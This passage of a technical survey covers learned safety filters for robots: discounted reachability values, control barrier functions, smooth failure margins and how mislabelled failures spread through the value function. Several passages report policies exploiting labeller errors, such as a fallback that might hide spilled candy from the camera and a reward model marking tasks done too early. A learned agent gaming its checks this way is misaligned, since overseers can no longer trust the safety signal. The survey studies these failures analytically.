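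Other researchers multiply the margins themselves by powers of γ. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* compares a discounted value function with an undiscounted reference for a point whose acceleration the controller sets. The values differed in size but crossed zero at nearly the same boundaries. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) works backwards over a fixed number of steps, so it doesn't need a discount to reach the right answer. It offers an optional discount because this rewards reaching a goal earlier and gives the learner a denser signal.

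Even when the sign of the value is exact, a neural network may find it hard to learn. Suppose the robot will fail once, 500 steps from now, and the failure counts as −1. With γ = 0.99, the current state has a value of −0.0066, while a safe state has a value of 0. A network's error would have to be less than a hundredth to separate them. With the usual discounted backup and margins of +1 and −1, the same two states have values of 0.987 and 1. The difference is again small, and the state that leads to failure also has a positive value when it should be negative.

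### Why a step-like margin cannot rank actions

A switching filter needs to know only whether the next state is safe. A control barrier function allows smaller corrections. It is a function B of the state that is positive only outside the failure set, and for which the robot can always find an action such that

B(s′) ≥ αB(s)

where α is a constant from 0 up to, but not including, 1. With α = 0.9, B may fall by at most a tenth in each step. A robot that starts with a positive B can then approach the edge of the safe set but never cross it. Among the actions that satisfy this condition, the filter chooses the one closest to the task policy's proposal. An α near 1 makes it correct the robot early, and a smaller α lets the robot come closer to danger first.

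The undiscounted safety value function can serve as B. From any safe state, the best action leads to a state whose value is at least as high, so at least one action satisfies the condition. But a filter also needs the value to differ between good actions and slightly worse ones.

Suppose a car approaches an obstacle with V = 0.5 and α = 0.9, so the next value must be at least 0.45. Driving straight would lead to 0.40, a slight turn to 0.46 and a sharp turn to 0.52. The filter chooses the slight turn. If the margin can only be +1 or −1, all three actions lead to a value of +1 as long as the car can still avoid a collision afterwards, and the filter lets it drive straight. The value drops to −1 only when an action would make the collision unavoidable. By then a slight turn may no longer be enough, so the filter acts much like a switch.

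The discount doesn't solve this problem, because it only ranks states that are bound to fail, by how soon they fail. In the four-state chain, it gives C a value of −0.8 and D a value of −1, but the safe states A and B both keep a value of +1.

In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, Nakamura and colleagues call such value functions saturated. They demonstrate the effect on a simulated car, computing the value function on a grid so that errors in reinforcement learning can't explain it. With a classifier as the margin, all the sampled steering commands had similarly high values. With a smooth margin, about half the commands had noticeably lower values than the rest.

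### A bound on the slope of the value function

Nakamura and colleagues also prove a relation between the slope of the margin and the slope of the value function. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest ratio between a change in its output and the change in its input that causes it. Let L_ℓ and L_V be the Lipschitz constants of the margin and the discounted value function. Let L_f be the corresponding constant of the robot's dynamics, which limits how much farther apart two states can move in one step under the same action. If γL_f < 1, then

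L_V ≤ L_ℓ · max{1, (1 − γ)/(1 − γL_f)}

To see why, compare the values of two nearby states. Each value is (1 − γ) times the current margin plus γ times a minimum, taken over the current margin and the best next value. If the current margin is the smaller term at the state with the lower value, the two values differ by no more than the two margins do, which gives the factor 1. Otherwise, apply to both states the action that is best for the state with the higher value. The next states are at most L_f times as far apart as the current ones, so their values differ by at most L_V · L_f times the original distance. This gives

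L_V ≤ (1 − γ)L_ℓ + γL_f L_V

and solving for L_V gives the other factor.

If the dynamics never move two states apart, L_f is at most 1 and the value function is no steeper than the margin. With γ = 0.9 and L_f = 1.05, the value function can be up to 1.8 times as steep as the margin. With the γ of 0.995 that Nakamura and colleagues used for training, it can be up to 4.9 times as steep for L_f = 1.004 and up to 200 times as steep for L_f = 1.005. Above about 1.00503, the theorem gives no bound.

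Ordinary systems exceed that limit. The simulated car in this work drives 0.1 metres per step, and two cars with slightly different headings drift apart, so L_f is about 1.05 with positions in metres and headings in radians. Contact between objects can push L_f much higher, because a tiny difference in position may determine whether a gripper catches or misses a bag. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that contacts can weaken the bound and that the assumptions may not hold in the latent space of a world model.

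The inequality also gives only an upper bound. It proves that a smooth margin is enough for a smooth value function when the condition on L_f holds, but it does not prove that a smooth margin is required, which is how they interpret it. A steep margin can produce a flat value function. For example, if failure is unavoidable from every state and every failure has a margin of −1, the undiscounted V is −1 everywhere, however abruptly the margin changes. A gentle slope also doesn't guarantee a useful value function, since a constant margin has no slope but provides no information.

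The stronger argument for a graded margin is that a two-valued margin restricts the undiscounted V to two values, so V has to jump at the edge of the unsafe set and stay flat on either side.

### Smooth margins from yes-or-no labels

Annotators can't easily provide graded labels, so Nakamura and colleagues changed the loss function and kept the binary labels. They borrowed the idea from Wasserstein GANs. A GAN, or generative adversarial network, trains an image generator against a second network that learns to distinguish real images from generated ones. The Wasserstein version limits the slope of the second network so that its scores change gradually. The filter needs only this second network, which here distinguishes safe from failed latent states. Its loss has three parts:

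L = λ_W (mean of ℓ over failed states − mean of ℓ over safe states)
  + λ_gp · mean of (‖∇ℓ(ẑ)‖ − β)²
  + λ_sign · L_sign

The first part pushes safe outputs up and failed outputs down, and on its own would push them apart without limit. The second part, the gradient penalty, keeps the slope near a chosen constant β at random points ẑ on straight lines between a safe and a failed latent state. Together they favour a margin that changes steadily between the two classes, whereas an ordinary classifier's output may change abruptly.

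Neither of these parts determines where the margin crosses zero. Adding 5 to every output changes neither the difference between the means nor the slopes, but could make every failed state look safe. The third part sets the zero level by penalising outputs with the wrong sign. It is the hinge loss from the previous section with δ = 0, which works here because the first part already rules out an output that is zero everywhere.

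The resulting margin roughly reflects distance in latent space, which may have little to do with physical distance. β is a slope per unit of latent distance, and Nakamura and colleagues set it to 0.1 for the simulated car and 0.02 for the real arm. They chose β from the average slope at the start of training, then tuned the weight λ_W so that the outputs did not go far beyond 1. A margin of 0.3 therefore doesn't correspond to 30 centimetres, or to a particular number of Skittles left in the bag.

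Two images of the same safe bag can be far apart in latent space because the camera or the arm has moved. If a safe and an unsafe state share one latent state, no loss function can give them different margins. The points on the straight lines may not correspond to any possible image, and the penalty makes the margin smooth there without any evidence about how close those points are to a spill.

A useful filter needs more than a smooth margin, because reinforcement learning normally explores only the fallback policy's actions. The value network must then evaluate the task policy's actions without having been trained on them. Nakamura and colleagues therefore generated half of the imagined runs with the task policy and half with the fallback. In a test where the arm repeated a fixed diagonal lift, a filter trained without this mixture moved erratically and spilled candy in 20 per cent of trials.

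### Smaller corrections in simulation

For the simulated car, Nakamura and colleagues compared the gradient-penalty margin with an ordinary classifier trained on the same data. Along 100 unfiltered trajectories, the largest one-step jump in the margin averaged 1.2 without the penalty and 0.17 with it. The F1 score was 0.981 without the penalty and 0.991 with it.

The smooth margin's higher F1 score came from fewer false alarms, which fell from 2.5 per cent of all states with the classifier to 0.60 per cent. Missed failures rose from 0.63 to 1.0 per cent of all states. About 14 per cent of the states were failures, so the smooth margin missed roughly 7 per cent of them and the classifier missed about 5 per cent.

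They then used each margin in a switching filter and in a filter based on a control barrier function. LatentCBF is their name for the second filter when it uses the smooth margin. The size of an override is the average difference between the task policy's turn rate and the filter's, in radians per second. The car could turn at up to 2 radians per second in either direction.

| Margin | Filter | Average override | Trajectories without a collision |
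|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | – | 41% |
| Ordinary classifier | Switch | 1.5 | 97% |
| Ordinary classifier | Control barrier function | 1.3 | 97% |
| Gradient penalty | Switch | 2.0 | 100% |
| Gradient penalty | Control barrier function | 1.1 | 100% |

Replacing the switching filter with a barrier filter reduced the average override by 45 per cent with the smooth margin and by 13 per cent with the classifier. These reductions have different baselines, because the smooth margin made the switching filter's overrides larger and so left more room for improvement. Comparing the two barrier filters directly shows a smaller gain, from 1.3 to 1.1.

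That gain also depended on α, which is 0.95 in the table. With α = 0.7, both barrier filters had an average override of 1.3. Changing α did not change the classifier's average, which fits the account of saturation. If every safe action has nearly the same value, a stricter limit on how far the value may fall excludes hardly any more of them. With the smooth margin, the designer could use α to choose how early the filter began to correct the car.

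### More completed lifts on the real arm

The real arm had to lift an open bag of Skittles under a task policy that had learned both safe and unsafe grasps. Nakamura and colleagues ran 20 trials from each of three starting positions. Without a filter, the policy always spilled the candy from one position, always succeeded from another, and spilled the candy in 85 per cent of trials from the third. They counted a trial as a stall if the robot neither spilled any candy nor lifted the bag.

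| Margin | Filter | Spills | Stalls | Safe lifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Gradient penalty | Switch | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Ordinary classifier | Control barrier function | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Gradient penalty | Control barrier function | 0% | 20% | 80% |

Every filter prevented every spill, including the one with the ordinary classifier, but the robot finished more lifts only when it used both the smooth margin and the barrier filter. With the other two filters, it finished no more lifts than with the unfiltered policy, because they turned spills into stalls. Either change alone left the success rate at 38 per cent.

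Most of the improvement came from the position where the unfiltered policy always spilled. LatentCBF succeeded there in all 20 trials, compared with 2 for the switch and none for the barrier filter with the classifier. From the mixed position, LatentCBF succeeded in 8 of 20 trials, compared with 1 for the switch and 3 for the barrier filter with the classifier. It stalled in the other 12, and Nakamura and colleagues suggest that its corrections sometimes led the task policy into situations its training data did not cover.

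There were no spills in 60 trials, so the experiment can't show whether the smooth margin makes spills more or less likely. The true spill rate for any of the filters could still plausibly be as high as about 5 per cent.

The barrier filter also had to evaluate actions quickly. At each step, it sampled and evaluated 7,600 actions in about 10 milliseconds, using a network that estimates an action's value directly. Predicting the next state with the world model took 115 milliseconds for only 30 actions, and the computer ran out of memory at 50. The direct method is far more practical, but the filter then depends on how accurately the network ranks actions that neither the task policy nor the fallback has tried.

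### Margins for a target set

A reach-avoid problem needs a second margin r for the target. A designer could train r on images of finished and unfinished tasks in the same way as ℓ, and its size would matter for the same reason. Suppose the robot can safely reach the target in k steps. Let r be −c until it arrives, and let m be the smaller of the two margins on arrival. The discounted backup of Hsu and colleagues then gives

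V = −c + (c + m)γᵏ

This value is positive only while γᵏ > c/(c + m). With γ = 0.99 and c = m = 1, a robot more than 68 steps from the target counts as unable to reach it. If the target classifier is less confident and m is only 0.1, the limit is 9 steps. This error is conservative, as the first section explained.

The backup of Li and colleagues multiplies the future value by γ. In the same example it gives V = mγᵏ, which stays positive at any distance, so designers don't need to train with a series of increasing discount factors. Arriving earlier also gives a higher value, so the policy tends to reach the target quickly. *Solving Reach- and Stabilize-Avoid Problems Using Discounted Reachability* (2025) likewise proves that the sign of a discounted value function in continuous time identifies the correct set for every discount rate.

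A discount can also smooth a value function that would jump even with smooth margins. In a one-dimensional example by Li and colleagues, a state x moves away from zero by 1 per cent of its size at each step. The controller can push it by up to 0.01 and a disturbance by up to 0.005. The controller has to bring x below −1 while keeping it above −2. It can overcome the drift and the worst disturbance only if x starts below 0.5, so the undiscounted value jumps at 0.5, although both margins are smooth. With Li and colleagues' discount and γ below about 0.990, the value changes gradually and its sign is still correct.

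Even a hand-written target margin can have an arbitrary scale. Li and colleagues also consider a drone that has to overtake another on the way through a gate. To be in the target set, it must be ahead of the other drone, moving faster towards the gate, and less than 0.3 metres from the gate's centre both sideways and vertically. A single margin for this set has to compare distances in metres with a difference in speed in metres per second. The designer can choose any positive conversion factor between them without changing the target set. But with Hsu and colleagues' backup, that choice can change which starting states count as able to reach the set.

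## What do wrong labels do to the safety value function?

A wrong label is either a false alarm, which marks a safe state as failed, or a missed failure, which marks a failed state as safe. Either mistake can give the margin the wrong sign at that state, and the safety backup can then spread the error to states whose own labels are correct. Nakamura and colleagues say that their filter has no formal guarantee because the world model, the failure classifier and the value function may all contain errors, and they leave the study of how an error in one part affects the others to future work. If only the margin is wrong, much of the effect follows from the definition of V.

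### A bound that holds but rarely helps

Suppose the learned margin ℓ̂ differs from the true margin ℓ by at most e at every state. Let V̂ and V be the value functions computed from the two margins with the same model of the robot. Then

|V̂(s) − V(s)| ≤ e for every state s

To prove this without a discount, fix a starting state and a policy. At every step of the resulting trajectory, ℓ̂ is at most ℓ + e, so the minimum of ℓ̂ along the trajectory is at most the minimum of ℓ plus e. This holds for every policy, so taking the supremum over policies gives V̂ ≤ V + e. Swapping the two margins gives V ≤ V̂ + e.

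The proof starts from the definition of V because the undiscounted backup also has false solutions, as the first section showed. *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary bellman operator* (2024) reports that adding known safe states to the training data helped keep a network trained on such a backup from collapsing to a false solution.

With a discount, the bound follows from the backup itself, because minima and maxima never widen a difference. Let d be the largest difference between V̂ and V. In the discounted backup, the term (1 − γ)ℓ changes by at most (1 − γ)e, and the minimum changes by at most e or d, whichever is larger. Therefore

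d ≤ (1 − γ)e + γ max{e, d}

If d were larger than e, this would become d ≤ (1 − γ)e + γd, which simplifies to d ≤ e, a contradiction. So d is at most e. By the same argument, the error in V in a reach-avoid problem is at most the larger of the errors in the safety margin and the target margin.

The bound is useful when the margin is a measured distance. If the measurements are never off by more than 2 centimetres, the undiscounted V is also never off by more than 2 centimetres, and a filter that requires a value above 2 centimetres never accepts a state from which failure is unavoidable.

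A wrong label is a much larger error. If the margin is +1 for safe states and −1 for failed ones, one wrong label creates an error of 2. The theorem then guarantees only that V̂ and V differ by at most 2, which is true of any two functions with values between −1 and 1. A filter would need a threshold of 2 to be sure of rejecting every unsafe state, and it would then reject every safe state too, because no state has a value above 1.

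Squashing the classifier's output less strongly doesn't change this. The function tanh(0.1ℓ) from *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* turns raw outputs of 5 and −5 into 0.46 and −0.46. Confusing the two is then an error of 0.92, which is still the full distance between a typical safe state and a typical failed one.

The bound also depends on the largest error at any state. A classifier that labels 999 in every 1,000 states correctly may have an average error of 0.002, but its largest error is still 2.

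A wrong label doesn't always produce a wrong margin, because a classifier trained on many similar images can be right despite an isolated labeling mistake. Tabbara and colleagues describe a more direct method, in which a vision-language model classifies an image as violating a constraint or not, and the margin is a negative constant for "failure" and a positive one for "no failure". Every wrong answer then makes the margin wrong by the full difference between the two constants. They also suggest training a classifier on these answers. This would smooth out scattered mistakes, but the classifier would learn any mistake that the model makes consistently.

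### One wrong label in a corridor

How far a label error spreads through the value function depends on which moves the robot can make. One example is a ten-cell corridor in which the robot must move forward one cell at each step until it reaches cell 10, where it can rest safely. The corridor has no hazards, so the true margin and value are +1 in every cell.

Suppose the classifier raises a false alarm at cell 7. The backup gives cell 7 a value of −1. Cell 6 leads only to cell 7, so its value is min{+1, −1} = −1, and the same calculation gives −1 for each cell from 5 back to 1. One wrong label out of ten therefore reverses seven of the ten values, and only cells 8, 9 and 10 keep their correct value.

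If the robot can also go from cell 6 to cell 8 through a correctly labeled side cell, the false alarm affects only cell 7. Cell 6 then gets min{+1, max{−1, +1}} = +1, and so do cells 1 to 5.

Letting the robot halt in any cell also confines the wrong values to cell 7, because waiting in cell 6 counts as safe. But the filter would never let the robot past cell 6. If the task is to reach cell 10, the reach-avoid value of cells 1 to 7 is −1 whether or not the robot can halt.

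For missed failures, suppose there is a real pit at cells 5 to 7 and the robot must again move on at every step. The correct value is now −1 in cells 1 to 7. If the classifier misses only cell 5, that cell's value is still min{+1, −1} = −1 because the robot has to go on to cell 6, so no value changes.

But suppose the robot can halt in cell 5, at the near end of the pit, and in no earlier cell. If it stays there forever, its lowest margin is +1, so cell 5 gets a value of +1. Cells 1 to 4 lead to cell 5 and also get +1. All five values are wrong, and the filter would let the robot walk into the pit.

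| Corridor | Wrong labels | Cells with the wrong value |
|---|---|---|
| No hazard, robot must move on | False alarm at 7 | 1 to 7 |
| No hazard, detour around 7 | False alarm at 7 | 7 |
| No hazard, robot can halt anywhere | False alarm at 7 | 7 |
| Pit at 5–7, robot must move on | 5 missed | none |
| Pit at 5–7, robot must move on | 7 missed | 7 |
| Pit at 5–7, robot can halt in 5 | 5 missed | 1 to 5 |
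| Pit at 5–7, robot must move on | 5, 6 and 7 missed | 1 to 7 |

In many real failures, the robot can remain in the failed state indefinitely, because spilled candy stays on the table and a toppled block stays flat. Missing a spill in one image is therefore harmless if the classifier labels the next image of it correctly. But if the classifier never recognises a certain kind of spill, the value function will count that failed state as one where the robot can safely stay.

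A discount limits how far a false alarm spreads, just as it does for a real failure. With γ = 0.9 and a false alarm at cell 7 in the one-way corridor, cell 1 has a value of −0.06. A cell added before cell 1 would have a value of +0.04 and count as safe. *λ-Reachability* reports that one-step updates don't reliably carry violations back to distant states, so a trained network may spread a false alarm even less far than the exact calculation does. It may also miss distant real failures for the same reason.

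### Blocking every way out or opening one

The corridor results follow a general rule, which is easiest to state for margins of +1 and −1. A safe state looks unsafe only if every safe trajectory from it contains a false alarm, whereas an unsafe state looks safe if the classifier misses every failure along even one trajectory from it.

When a robot has more options, false alarms do less harm and missed failures do more. An arm that can approach a bag from many directions can go around a false alarm, but it also has many ways to reach a failure that the classifier missed. A fast vehicle on a narrow track has few options, so a single false alarm can block the track.

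The simulated car from the first section lies in between. Its tightest turning circle has a radius of 0.8 metres. Suppose the classifier raises a false alarm over a disc of radius ρ on open ground. By the same geometry, a car heading straight for the centre can avoid the disc only if it is at least √(ρ² + 1.6ρ) metres away. If the radius is 5 centimetres, that distance is 29 centimetres, nearly six times the radius. For the real obstacle, whose radius is 0.5 metres, it is about twice the radius. Small false alarms therefore reach further relative to their size, although they affect only cars heading roughly towards them.

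If the labels missed a patch in the middle of the obstacle, the set of safe states for this car would not change. The car drives at a constant speed, so it would have to cross correctly labelled parts of the obstacle to enter the patch and again to leave it. Researchers can check V against an exact solution for this car, but they can learn little from this check about how missed failures affect a robot that can stand still.

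Raising a margin never lowers V, so errors of one type can only move the values in one direction. If all the classifier's mistakes are false alarms, then V̂ ≤ V, and any state with a positive V̂ is safe. This guarantee no longer holds if the classifier misses failures, because V̂ can then exceed V.

False alarms can still cause a real failure once V̂ is negative. Suppose cell 6 leads either to cell 7, which is safe but has a false alarm, or to a side passage of one safe cell that ends in a pit. With γ = 0.9, cell 7 has a value of −1 and the passage has a value of −0.8, because its failure is a step further away. The fallback policy picks the higher value and takes the robot into the pit. Without a discount, both options have a value of −1, so the policy could choose either one.

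### How training seeks out missed failures

Missed failures do harm out of proportion to their number because the backup takes a maximum over actions. Nakamura and colleagues train the fallback policy inside the world model, where it shifts towards actions with higher values. If the classifier gives a failed state a margin of +1, actions leading there gain value and the fallback policy goes there more often. Nobody labels the imagined states, so nothing in this loop corrects the mistake.

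Suppose a failure has become unavoidable, but the robot can still choose among 100 different failed states to come to rest in. If the classifier misses each one independently with a probability of 1 per cent, the chance that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 per cent. A fully trained fallback would head for a missed state whenever there is one, so a classifier that recognises 99 per cent of failures would be wrong about the robot's final state most of the time. With the bag of candy, a fallback might learn to set the bag down on top of the spilled pieces, where the camera can't see them.

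No latent safety filter study discussed so far reports how often its fallback ends up in a missed failure. The effect is well documented for learned rewards, which specify what a robot should seek rather than avoid. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) used a vision-language model to classify from video whether a simulated arm had completed an assembly task, and trained a policy on those labels alone. Over five training runs, the model's reward rose, but the arm never completed the task. The model often labelled the task complete too early, in some tasks while the arm was still picking up the object.

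A reach-avoid problem contains a judgement of this kind, because a second classifier may decide whether the robot has reached its target. In the one-way corridor, the pit is at cells 5 to 7 and the target is at cell 10. If the target classifier wrongly labels cell 3 as a target, the backup gives that cell a value of min{+1, max{+1, −1}} = +1, and cells 1 and 2 also get +1, even though the robot must still move on into the pit. A false arrival therefore acts like a missed failure, because a single one makes every state that leads to it look successful. A missed arrival acts like a false alarm and does harm only if the robot cannot safely reach any other target state that the classifier recognises.

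*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) found the same asymmetry in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent received extra rewards for following written instructions. Agents that sometimes received these rewards without following the instructions did worse than an agent that never received any, which the paper treats as the extreme case of missed successes. All the agents maximised a sum of rewards, so the results don't show how large the effect would be for a safety value function. In both cases, though, the effect arises because the learner moves towards errors in its favour.

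A policy can also learn to exploit a labeller's errors when the labeller is making its best guess. *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (Li, Chen et al., 2022) describes a vehicle that must pass a traffic light on its way out and again on its way back. The vehicle can see only forwards, so it can't see the light's colour when it reverses through the intersection. If the light is green more often than red, a labeller that always chooses the likelier answer reports that a reversing vehicle has not run a red light. Training a policy on those labels encourages it to reverse through the intersection without waiting, because the labeller then misses every red light the vehicle runs. This can happen even if the labeller is right about most ordinary journeys.

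### How errors add up along a path

If a classifier raises a false alarm at each state with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false alarm along a path of T states is

1 − (1 − p)ᵀ

For p = 0.01 and T = 100, this is 63 per cent, so a classifier that labels 99 per cent of safe states correctly would, more often than not, make the first cell of a one-way corridor of 100 cells look unsafe. Alternative routes reduce the risk quickly. If ten separate routes of 100 cells lead to the goal, the chance that they all contain a false alarm is about 1 per cent.

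Real classifier errors are correlated. Consecutive camera images are nearly identical, so the classifier tends to get a whole run of them right or wrong. It also gives the same answer every time the robot returns to the same latent state, so repeat visits don't correct a wrong label. Its errors are also concentrated on certain objects and views. In *RM-VLM*, Parac and Ardon (2026) asked a vision-language model about images of a simulated robot scene. The model correctly judged whether a cube was in a drawer in 99 per cent of frames, but whether a window was fully open in only 59 per cent.

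If errors last for 20 frames at a time and the average error rate is still 1 per cent, a path of 100 frames consists of five blocks. The chance of at least one false alarm is then about 5 per cent, compared with 63 per cent when errors are independent. False alarms are rarer along any one path, but each covers a longer stretch. Missed failures become far more dangerous. If a spill stays in view for 20 frames, the chance of missing it in all of them is 0.01²⁰, or practically zero, when errors are independent, but it can be as high as 1 per cent when they come in blocks.

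Treating linked errors as independent can also produce false confidence. In another example from Li, Chen and colleagues, a household robot must make sure the dishes are clean but cannot see them until it enters the kitchen. The chance that they were clean from the start is one in three. If the robot treats each time step outside the kitchen as a new, independent one-in-three chance, its estimate that the dishes have been clean at some point is 1 − (2/3)ᵗ after t steps. After ten steps the estimate is 98 per cent, but the true probability is still one in three. A filter would make the same mistake if it combined the classifier's outputs for a run of nearly identical images and counted each one as separate evidence.

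### Controlled tests with flipped labels

No one seems to have published an experiment that flips a known share of failure labels, recomputes a reachability value function and counts how many states change sign. Seo and colleagues came closest with their car experiment, but they varied the number of recordings, not the labels. Researchers have run controlled tests with wrong labels on other kinds of learner, and three of these are relevant here.

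Parac and Ardon studied reward machines, which are small automata that track a robot's progress through a task and move to the next stage when a label such as "on a red object" becomes true. They used an 8 × 8 grid world containing six coloured shapes. In one task the agent had to visit all six in a fixed order of colours. In the other it had to visit a red, a blue and a green object in turn while avoiding all triangles. They flipped each true label with a fixed probability, in both the training data and the tests of the trained policy, and judged success by the true state of the task. The table compares a policy that treated every label as correct with one that kept a probability for each stage of the automaton, averaged over five training runs.

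| Task | Labels flipped | Episodes with the wrong stage | Success, labels at face value | Success, with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of colours | 0% | – | 98% | 99% |
| Order of colours | 0.5% | 15% | 84% | 91% |
| Order of colours | 2% | 46% | 55% | 79% |
| Order of colours | 5% | 75% | 16% | 52% |
| Avoid triangles | 0% | – | 95% | 94% |
| Avoid triangles | 0.5% | 11% | 82% | 90% |
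| Avoid triangles | 2% | 37% | 70% | 85% |
| Avoid triangles | 5% | 64% | 42% | 79% |

The third column gives the share of episodes in which at least one flipped label put the automaton in the wrong stage when the policy treated every label as correct. These shares closely match the formula for independent errors, with about 30 chances of a harmful flip per episode in the first task and about 22 in the second. For the first task, the formula predicts 14, 45 and 79 per cent, and the observed shares are 15, 46 and 75 per cent.

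This is the most relevant of the three tests, because an automaton can preserve an error much as a minimum does. If a label wrongly marks a triangle as touched, the task counts as failed and no later label can undo it. But Parac and Ardon drew new random flips at every step, so the policy could neither plan a route around the errors nor learn to exploit them. A failure classifier makes the same mistake at the same latent state every time, so a policy can do both. Parac and Ardon also flipped labels in both directions at once, so their results don't separate the effect of false alarms from that of missed failures.

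Much of the loss may also have occurred during testing rather than training. The face-value policy succeeded about as often as the automaton stayed in the right stage. With 2 per cent of labels flipped, for example, the policy succeeded in 55 per cent of the ordering episodes, and the automaton was undisturbed in 54 per cent. A safety value function is different because it already contains the classifier's errors before the robot starts to move. In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) consider a case closer to that of the safety value function, where the automaton itself has to be learned from unreliable labels, and point out that label errors then produce an incorrect automaton.

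The vision-language model's errors in the robot scene show that an overall error rate is a poor guide to the damage. One task was to open a drawer and a window. The model's label for an open window was right in only 59 per cent of frames, but the policy that kept probabilities succeeded in 98 per cent of episodes, the same as with perfect labels. In a task that required closing and locking both, it succeeded in 53 per cent of episodes with the model's labels and 97 per cent with perfect ones. A different learning algorithm reached 92 per cent on that task with the same imperfect labels, so the damage also depended on the algorithm.

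Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, tested only false alarms. The language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 planned routes through five small grid worlds with hidden dangers. After each attempt it learned only which steps had been dangerous, and after every three attempts it wrote rules for the next ones. Gallego marked between 5 and 50 per cent of the harmless steps as dangerous and told the model that warnings might occasionally be wrong. With false warnings on half of the harmless steps, the final hidden safety score averaged 85 per cent of its value with correct warnings.

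That average understates the effect, because two of the five worlds were unaffected at every rate. In a world where the agent must not push a box into a corner, the score fell from 43 to 35 once a tenth of the harmless steps had false warnings. In a world with a punished shortcut, it fell from 41 to 17 at a rate of 20 per cent. These lower scores are the same as those for pushing the box straight into the corner and for taking the shortcut, so the agent apparently went back to the dangerous behaviour in both worlds. In the fifth world, the score fell sharply at a rate of 5 per cent but recovered at higher rates. Some of this may be chance, since there were only three random seeds. In Gallego's main experiment, the same model had a median score of 25 in the shortcut world with entirely correct warnings, compared with 41 here.

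The result only partly carries over to a safety filter. A language model given many inconsistent warnings can ignore some of them, and in this test it wrote rules that required a warning to occur in at least two episodes. The safety backup has no such step, so a single false alarm counts in full. Training a failure classifier on many labelled images is a closer parallel, since a classifier can also average out inconsistent labels. Gallego didn't test missed dangers, so the experiment gives no evidence about the error that does the most harm to a robot with many options.

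In the third test, *PAVE* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) flipped labels that rated how good a robot's actions were. A trained critic, a network that estimates how well an attempt is going, scored short stretches of recorded robot behaviour. The best 30 per cent in each task were labelled "positive" and the rest "negative". The policy learned from both kinds, with the label as an extra input, and always received "positive" when it ran. The test flipped some of the labels on the robot's own attempts and none on the human demonstrations.

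| Labels on the robot's own attempts | Success on LIBERO-Plus | Success on RoboTwin |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 87.0% | 45.2% |
| 10% flipped | 83.8% | 42.4% |
| 20% flipped | 82.7% | 41.1% |
| Shuffled at random | 81.7% | 39.6% |

On LIBERO-Plus and RoboTwin, two sets of simulated manipulation tasks, the policy lost three or four percentage points when 10 per cent of the labels were flipped. It lost only five or six when the labels carried no information at all (last row). Flipping 10 per cent of the labels therefore removed between half and three fifths of the benefit of having them, so the small loss may not indicate robustness.

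Very little of this carries over to a minimum-based backup. The labels rated actions relative to one another and did not mark failures. The policy imitated recorded behaviour, so it could not search for states with favourable errors, and correct demonstrations made up much of its training data. Zhao and colleagues warn that systematic errors on rare recovery states are a different risk from random label flips. Those states matter most for a safety filter, because a rare recovery may be the only detour that keeps a false alarm from spreading.

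## What happens when a failure is ambiguous or cannot be seen?

Researchers can flip a label in an experiment only if the image has a correct one, and some images in real recordings don't. Two people may disagree about whether a single piece of candy on the table counts as a spill, or agree that the candy spilled but mark different frames as the start. A failure may also be invisible to the camera, as when a pan of wax overheats before it visibly melts. A filter that has only the image then cannot reproduce the label, even if the label is correct. In each case, the classifier has to learn from similar latent states with different labels.

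### Agreement on what counts as a failure

Writing down a rule settles some disagreements about what counts as a failure. Nakamura and colleagues counted a lift as a failure if even one Skittle fell out of the bag. In a task with a bottle of rice, *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* counts a spill only if more than five grains are visible. Both rules are reasonable, but they would give opposite labels to a plate with three grains on it.

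Trained annotators disagree even with written rules. For *RoboGaze* (2026), two people independently checked each of 914 videos of robots handling objects. The annotators had four hours of training and 30 practice clips. Their agreement on whether a video contained a failure had a Cohen's κ of 0.74. This statistic corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

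About 77 per cent of the videos contained a failure. Two annotators who reported failures at random at that rate would agree on about 65 per cent of the videos, so a κ of 0.74 corresponds to agreement on about 91 per cent. On the other 9 per cent or so, one annotator reported a failure and the other didn't.

Agreement fell as videos got longer, from a κ of 0.77 for videos of up to 15 seconds to 0.63 for those over 80 seconds. κ was 0.81 for failures to follow the instruction and 0.63 for physically implausible events. Agreement on severity ratings was only 0.58 on a similar scale, which is another reason not to ask people for graded margins.

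Generative models produced all these videos, so some of the failures are physically impossible, such as a hand passing through a cup. *RoboGaze* also leaves safety out of its failure categories. The 0.74 is therefore only indirect evidence of how well people would agree about spills or toppled blocks.

People may agree more often when they already know that an attempt failed. In *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026), three reviewers sorted 30 failed episodes into failures of planning, navigation and manipulation. They agreed on 26, for a κ of 0.86. But a failure classifier needs labels for whether an attempt failed at all, which is harder to judge.

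For *FailPoint-X* (2026), the annotator could answer "uncertain" when the images were inconclusive. A safe-or-failed label has no such option, so the classifier gets no record of the annotator's doubt. One person made all 756 of these records, so they don't show how often a second person would have agreed.

### Mixed labels and the make-up of the dataset

Suppose several images share one latent state z, and n_fail of them have the label "failed" and n_safe the label "safe". The hinge loss averages over each class separately, so these images contribute

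(n_safe / N_safe) · ReLU(δ − ℓ) + (n_fail / N_fail) · ReLU(δ + ℓ)

where ℓ is the classifier's output at z and N_safe and N_fail are the totals for the whole dataset. Between −δ and δ, both terms are straight lines. Raising ℓ by one unit lowers the first term by n_safe / N_safe and raises the second by n_fail / N_fail. Outside that range the loss only grows, so the lowest loss is at one of the two ends. It is at −δ, which means "failed", if

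n_fail / N_fail > n_safe / N_safe

Let q be the share of failed labels at z and p the share in the whole dataset. The condition is then q/p > (1 − q)/(1 − p), which simplifies to

q > p

The classifier therefore classifies a mixed state as failed when failures are more common there than in the dataset as a whole. The share of "failed" labels at that state must exceed 10 per cent if failures make up 10 per cent of the dataset, and 50 per cent if they make up half.

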